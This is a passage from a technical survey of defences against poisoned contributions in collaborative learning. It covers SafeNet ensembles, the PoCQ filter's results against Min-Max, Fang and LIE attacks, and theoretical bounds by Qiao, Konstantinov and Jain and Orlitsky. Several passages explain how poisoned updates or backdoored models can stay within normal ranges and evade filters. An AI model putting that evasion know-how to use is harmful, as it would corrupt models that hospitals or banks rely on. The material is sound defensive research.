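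The hospital may not notice that its model no longer counts, because SafeNet keeps the pass bits secret. The servers could reveal each bit to the model's owner alone, but that would give corrupted owners the same information. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would keep the hospital's model in the ensemble, and the stricter threshold wouldn't have stopped a well-made backdoor.

A filter could also reject part of a contribution and keep the rest. *Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models under partial corruptions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for mixture models, which describe a population as several overlapping groups. Suppose four machines each estimate three groups, and three machines send one false estimate each, each for a different group. Only one machine is entirely clean, so a filter that accepts or rejects whole machines has no clean majority to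 rely on. But every group still has three honest estimates out of four, and a filter that works group by group can use them.

Their method assumes that all the machines hold random samples of the same data, and a neural network doesn't split into parts this neatly. The nearest equivalent for an ensemble would be to count a model's vote only for the classes on which it tests well. This would need no extra secure predictions, but 100 validation examples spread over ten classes leave only about ten per class. SafeNet's experiments did not include this approach.

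### Attackers who prepare for the test

An attacker who knows what a filter measures can submit something that looks normal by that measure. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) tested a new filter against such attacks in *PoCQ*. PoCQ is a form of federated learning without a central server, not an ensemble. Each participant sends its update to four to six others, who compare it with the updates they already hold. The recipients reject it if at least two of the model's four layers changed far more or far less than is typical, or if the update points against the typical direction.

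The test had 20 participants, four of them corrupted, who trained on images of colon tissue with a moderately uneven mix of classes. Two of the five attacks are undisguised. One adds random noise to the update and the other reverses it. The other three, called Min-Max, Fang and LIE (short for "a little is enough"), use the honest updates from the same round to keep the corrupted ones within the normal range. A real attacker on PoCQ would not see all of those honest updates, so in this respect the test was harder than real use. The table shows the share of updates that PoCQ and two earlier systems, VBFL and LBFL, excluded on uneven data.

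| Attack | PoCQ, corrupted | PoCQ, honest | VBFL, corrupted | VBFL, honest | LBFL, corrupted | LBFL, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.5% | – | 10.4% | – | 80.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.0% | 0.3% | 51.1% | 4.9% | 91.8% | 77.3% |
| Reversed update | 91.0% | 0.0% | 68.6% | 7.8% | 92.3% | 79.1% |
| Min-Max | 5.0% | 0.7% | 25.0% | 7.8% | 96.4% | 77.8% |
| Fang | 7.5% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
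| LIE | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 7.7% | 72.6% |
| Average of the attacks | 39.3% | 1.1% | 28.9% | 7.7% | 57.6% | 76.5% |

PoCQ caught almost all the corrupted updates from the two crude attacks and almost none from the other three. LBFL caught the most corrupted updates, 58% on average, but it also excluded 77% of the honest ones, so an honest update was more likely to be excluded than a corrupted one. LBFL excluded honest updates at a similar rate when there were no attacks, so the uneven data seem to explain most of its mistakes.

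Those figures count updates in single rounds. Across the five attack runs, LBFL suspended 42 of the 80 honest participants at some point, VBFL suspended 25, and PoCQ suspended 4. Of the 20 corrupted participants, LBFL and VBFL each caught 12 and PoCQ caught 8. PoCQ's designers ran this comparison, though on uneven data they gave LBFL and VBFL the most lenient settings at which training still worked.

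Abed and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each update and the typical direction. It averaged 0.69 for updates from the LIE attack and only 0.23 for honest updates. Honest updates differ from one another because the participants' data differ, while an attacker can aim for the middle of the group. A similarity threshold strict enough to exclude the LIE updates would therefore exclude most honest participants first.

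These subtle attacks also did little damage. Under LIE, plain averaging with no defence reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 77.6% without an attack and 76.7% with PoCQ. But all five attacks are designed to lower overall accuracy, and a backdoor can do harm without lowering it.

Weak attacks can also do harm. When Abed and colleagues halved the strength of the random noise, PoCQ's detection rate fell from 93% to 13%. At the lowest strength it caught 2%, and accuracy was 74.7%, about three points below the run without an attack. They conclude that there is little to defend against at these strengths. The three-point gap may be due to chance, since each figure appears to come from a single run, but it is as large as most of the differences between defences in their experiments.

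PoCQ determines what a typical update looks like from the participants' own updates, so it fails once half the participants are corrupted. When eight of 20 participants reversed their updates, accuracy was still 77.6%. When ten did, PoCQ excluded 96% of the honest updates and accuracy fell to 13.2%.

Attacking an ensemble is easier than what these attackers did. SafeNet's filter is guaranteed only to let honest models pass, and it tests each model once, on ordinary examples. The attacker can check its own model's accuracy on similar examples before submitting it.

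### What no algorithm can do

*Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Mingda Qiao, 2018) shows that some of these difficulties would remain even with perfect tests and unlimited data. In Qiao's model, each owner has its own kind of records, and a single unknown rule determines the correct label for every record. Honest owners supply random records with correct labels. Corrupted owners can supply anything and can work together. The aim is to give every honest owner a classifier that is accurate on its kind of records.

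In general, no algorithm can learn a single classifier that works for everyone. Suppose only hospitals A and B have ever seen a certain rare condition, and A labels it dangerous while B labels it harmless. The records would look the same whether A or B were lying, so no algorithm could identify the liar more reliably than a coin toss, even with infinitely many records. This limit applies to SafeNet, which gives every client the same answer. SafeNet's theorem avoids the limit by assuming that all honest examples come from the same distribution, in which case other hospitals would have seen the condition too.

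The problem becomes solvable if A and B can receive different classifiers, each based on that hospital's own labels. The question is then how many records this takes. Qiao defines the overhead as the total number of records needed by all owners together, divided by the number that a single owner would need to learn alone. If m owners each learn separately, the overhead is m. Qiao's algorithm reduces it to the order of

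t + ln m,

where t is the largest possible number of corrupted owners. (Qiao writes this as ηn + ln n, for n owners of whom a fraction η are corrupted.) With 100 owners, five of them corrupted, this is about 10 instead of 100, leaving out constant factors. The result holds when the number of owners is not large compared with the complexity of the classifier.

The algorithm works in rounds:

1. It looks for a group of at least 90% of the remaining owners whose records all fit a single classifier.
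2. It tests this classifier on fresh records from every remaining owner. Those for whom it is accurate take it and leave. With high probability, at least half of the owners leave in each round.
3. Once corrupted owners could make up more than a tenth of those remaining, it stops and trains a separate classifier for each of them.

Each round needs roughly as many records as one owner would need to learn alone, and the number of rounds grows with ln m. At most about 10t owners are left for the last step, which adds the term t. With 100 owners, three of them corrupted, the algorithm normally runs for at most two rounds and then trains separately for each remaining owner, of whom there are fewer than 30.

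No algorithm can improve on the term t, and the reason applies to the children's hospital. Qiao imagines that one honest owner holds all the informative records and that the other honest owners' records reveal nothing about the rule. Each corrupted owner imitates the informative one by supplying the same kind of records, labeled with a made-up rule. As a result, t + 1 owners all appear to hold the rare, valuable data. The algorithm cannot identify the honest one among them, so it has to collect enough records to learn an accurate rule for each.

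The other term is also unavoidable in the worst case. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) proves that an overhead of order ln m remains even when every owner is honest, again provided that the number of owners is not too large relative to the complexity of the classifier.

### Why the search may be slow

The first step of Qiao's algorithm tries every group that contains at least 90% of the owners. There are 211 such groups for 20 owners, which is manageable if training is quick, but about 19 trillion for 100 owners.

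Qiao suspects that no shortcut exists, because the search resembles a known hard problem. The owners can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each owner and a line between two dots if their owners' labels never contradict each other. A group whose records all fit together is then a clique, a set of dots that are all connected to one another. Finding a large clique is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. It remains NP-hard even if the graph is guaranteed to contain a clique with a fixed share of all the dots, and the task is only to find a much smaller one.

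This is evidence against speeding up this particular algorithm, but it does not rule out a completely different fast algorithm. Qiao conjectures that when the number of corrupted owners grows with m, every fast algorithm has an overhead nearly proportional to m, so the owners would gain almost nothing over learning separately. Nobody seems to have proved or refuted this since. If t is a small fixed number, an algorithm can try every set of corrupted owners in reasonable time, so the conjecture matters mainly for large groups with many corrupted owners.

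### Faster filters when honest owners are alike

The problem is much easier if all honest owners draw their records from the same distribution. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) analyses a filter for this case. The distance between two owners' datasets is defined as the largest gap between any allowed classifier's error rates on the two. The filter keeps a dataset if it is close to at least half of the others, and the owners then train on all the kept data. Since fewer than half of the owners are corrupted, every kept dataset must be close to at least one honest dataset, so it cannot do much harm even if it is poisoned.

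If each owner has s records, the trained model's error exceeds the best possible error by roughly

1/√((m − t)s) + (t/m)/√s,

leaving out constants and logarithms. With 20 owners, five of them corrupted, and 1,000 records each, this is 0.016. An owner learning alone would get 1/√1000, or 0.032. Honest owners therefore gain from cooperating even though a quarter of the group is working against them.

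Recruiting more owners shrinks the first term but not the second. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that if a fixed share of owners is corrupted, some error remains unless each owner contributes more records. Their lower bound on this error is very small, on the order of (t/m)/s.

The algorithm also benefits from knowing which owner supplied each record. If a quarter of the owners are corrupted and the group pools all the records, the attacker can sometimes keep the error above 4%, no matter how many records there are or how the training works. SafeNet keeps each owner's contributions separate.

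Owners with a small dataset that everybody trusts can also weight each owner's data by how closely it resembles that dataset, as Konstantinov and Lampert do in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019). This could settle the dispute between hospitals A and B, but only if the trusted dataset included the rare condition.

Neither method is guaranteed to run fast, and Konstantinov and colleagues do not analyse computing time. Researchers have found provably fast filters for the simpler task of estimating how often things occur. Suppose that 100 banks each report 400 payments and that the true share of night-time payments is 20%. An honest bank's share will typically be off by two percentage points by chance. A corrupted bank that reports 60% is easy to spot. Ten corrupted banks that each report 24% would escape notice, but they would move the average by only 0.4 points. If the records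 were pooled without bank labels, an attacker who controlled a tenth of them could mark all of that tenth as night-time payments and move the average by eight points.

Qiao and Valiant introduced this problem in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017). Their method takes time exponential in the number of categories and tolerates fewer than one corrupted batch in 900. The problem is hard because an attacker may hide in any combination of categories, and k categories have 2ᵏ combinations. A small batch also cannot be judged by itself, because even an honest one will look odd on some combination.

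*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a polynomial-time method that is proven to work with up to 40% corrupted batches. For a given combination, a batch scores zero if its share is within normal chance variation of the median. Otherwise its score is the squared distance from the median. The filter finds combinations with a high total score and deletes batches at random, favoring those with high scores, until the total is low. Each deleted batch has at least a 95% chance of being corrupted. The filter removes some honest batches and misses some corrupted ones, but the ones it misses are too close to the median to change the result much.

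*Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) extends these filters to smooth distributions over very many categories, and *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) does so in polynomial time. Jain and Orlitsky apply the idea to classifiers in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020). They prove that a suitable filter exists for any class of limited complexity, but their fast version covers only classifiers that split the range of a single number into intervals, such as a rule that flags payments between 900 and 1,000 euros.

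These results answer the question of speed for frequencies and for very simple classifiers. They do not bear on Qiao's conjecture, because they assume that honest owners' data have nearly the same distribution.

### Why the guarantees do not cover neural networks

Most of these theorems measure the complexity of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. They give only weak guarantees unless the number of records is much larger than the VC dimension. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least comparable to its number of weights. SafeNet's largest Fashion-MNIST network has about 134,000 weights, and each owner trained it on about 5,400 pictures.

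Memorisation also breaks the filters themselves. If a network is large enough to memorise the records of owners A and B together, some setting of its weights gets all of A's records right and all of B's wrong. By the definition of Konstantinov and colleagues, the two datasets are then as far apart as they can be. The same is true of every other pair, honest or not, so the filter can't use distance to tell corrupted owners from honest ones. Qiao's algorithm has the opposite problem, because a network that can memorise everyone's labels fits all the owners together, including the corrupted ones. The algorithm would detect a conflict only if owners gave the same record different labels.

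Even for models that don't memorise, there are usually too few owners for Jain and Orlitsky's classification guarantee to reach its full accuracy. That requires a number of owners on the order of the VC dimension divided by the square of the corrupted share. Logistic regression on 784-pixel images has a VC dimension of 785. If a tenth of the owners are corrupted, the formula gives 78,500 owners, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while SafeNet's experiments had between 10 and 100.

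Finally, all of these filters examine records, so, like the statistical tests in HOLMES, they don't check the finished models that SafeNet's owners submit.

### Finding culprits or limiting the damage

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into finding corrupted owners. Chaudhari and colleagues rely on the vote, which limits what a corrupted owner can do whether or not anyone detects it. Abed and colleagues, like the designers of the tracing systems, want to hold participants accountable.

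One reason to only limit the damage from corrupted owners, rather than try to identify them, is that identification often fails. PoCQ missed subtle attacks, and tracing missed most poisoned records with correct labels. Filters also exclude honest owners by mistake, which gives the remaining attackers a larger share of the group. In one experiment, PoCQ correctly removed six participants who had lied about other people's updates, but it also suspended four honest ones. That left four undetected attackers among ten active participants instead of 20, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

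Damage can also be limited without a majority of honest owners. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) studies users who repeatedly choose which forecasters to follow and share their experiences to learn faster. Its algorithm guarantees that additional users never make the results much worse, even if the overwhelming majority of them are dishonest. This setting differs from an ensemble that votes once on each case, because the users learn from many rounds of results. A group of banks that later finds out which payments were fraudulent might be able to use a similar approach.

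Corrupted owners lower accuracy for as long as the group tolerates them, which is the reason to identify them. In the earlier group of ten owners, two corrupted models always vote for the wrong answer and each honest model independently errs 20% of the time. The table shows how often the right answer wins a majority after the group removes two models.

| Models removed | Right answer wins |
|---|---|
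| None | 80% |
| Two corrupted | 94% |
| One corrupted, one honest | 85% |
| Two honest | 66% |

If each accusation has the same independent chance of being correct, removing two suspected models helps only when that chance is above about 40%. In the PoCQ experiments, 67% of the participants that PoCQ suspended were corrupted, compared with 32% for VBFL and 22% for LBFL. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from federated systems, but they suggest that a careful filter can exceed 40% and a careless one will do harm. But PoCQ made no correct exclusions against attacks like LIE. If no owner is corrupted, removing two models can only hurt the ensemble, and in this example it lowers the success rate from 97% to 94%.

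A vote also stops protecting the group once too many owners are corrupted. If nobody looks for corrupted owners, an attacker can keep the ones it has while taking over more, and the protection may fail suddenly, as it did in PoCQ when the number of corrupted participants rose from eight to ten. An attacker that faces no consequences can also try again each time the owners retrain their models.

Temporarily excluding a suspect requires less certainty than publicly accusing one. PoCQ makes this distinction by suspending participants whose updates look odd, at first for five rounds and then for longer each time, and expelling only those whose own published records prove that they broke the rules. In three tests with three, six and nine lying validators, it expelled all of them and no honest participants. It could identify the liars because their votes contradicted the numbers they had published.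 An owner who trains a poisoned model in private leaves no such contradiction.
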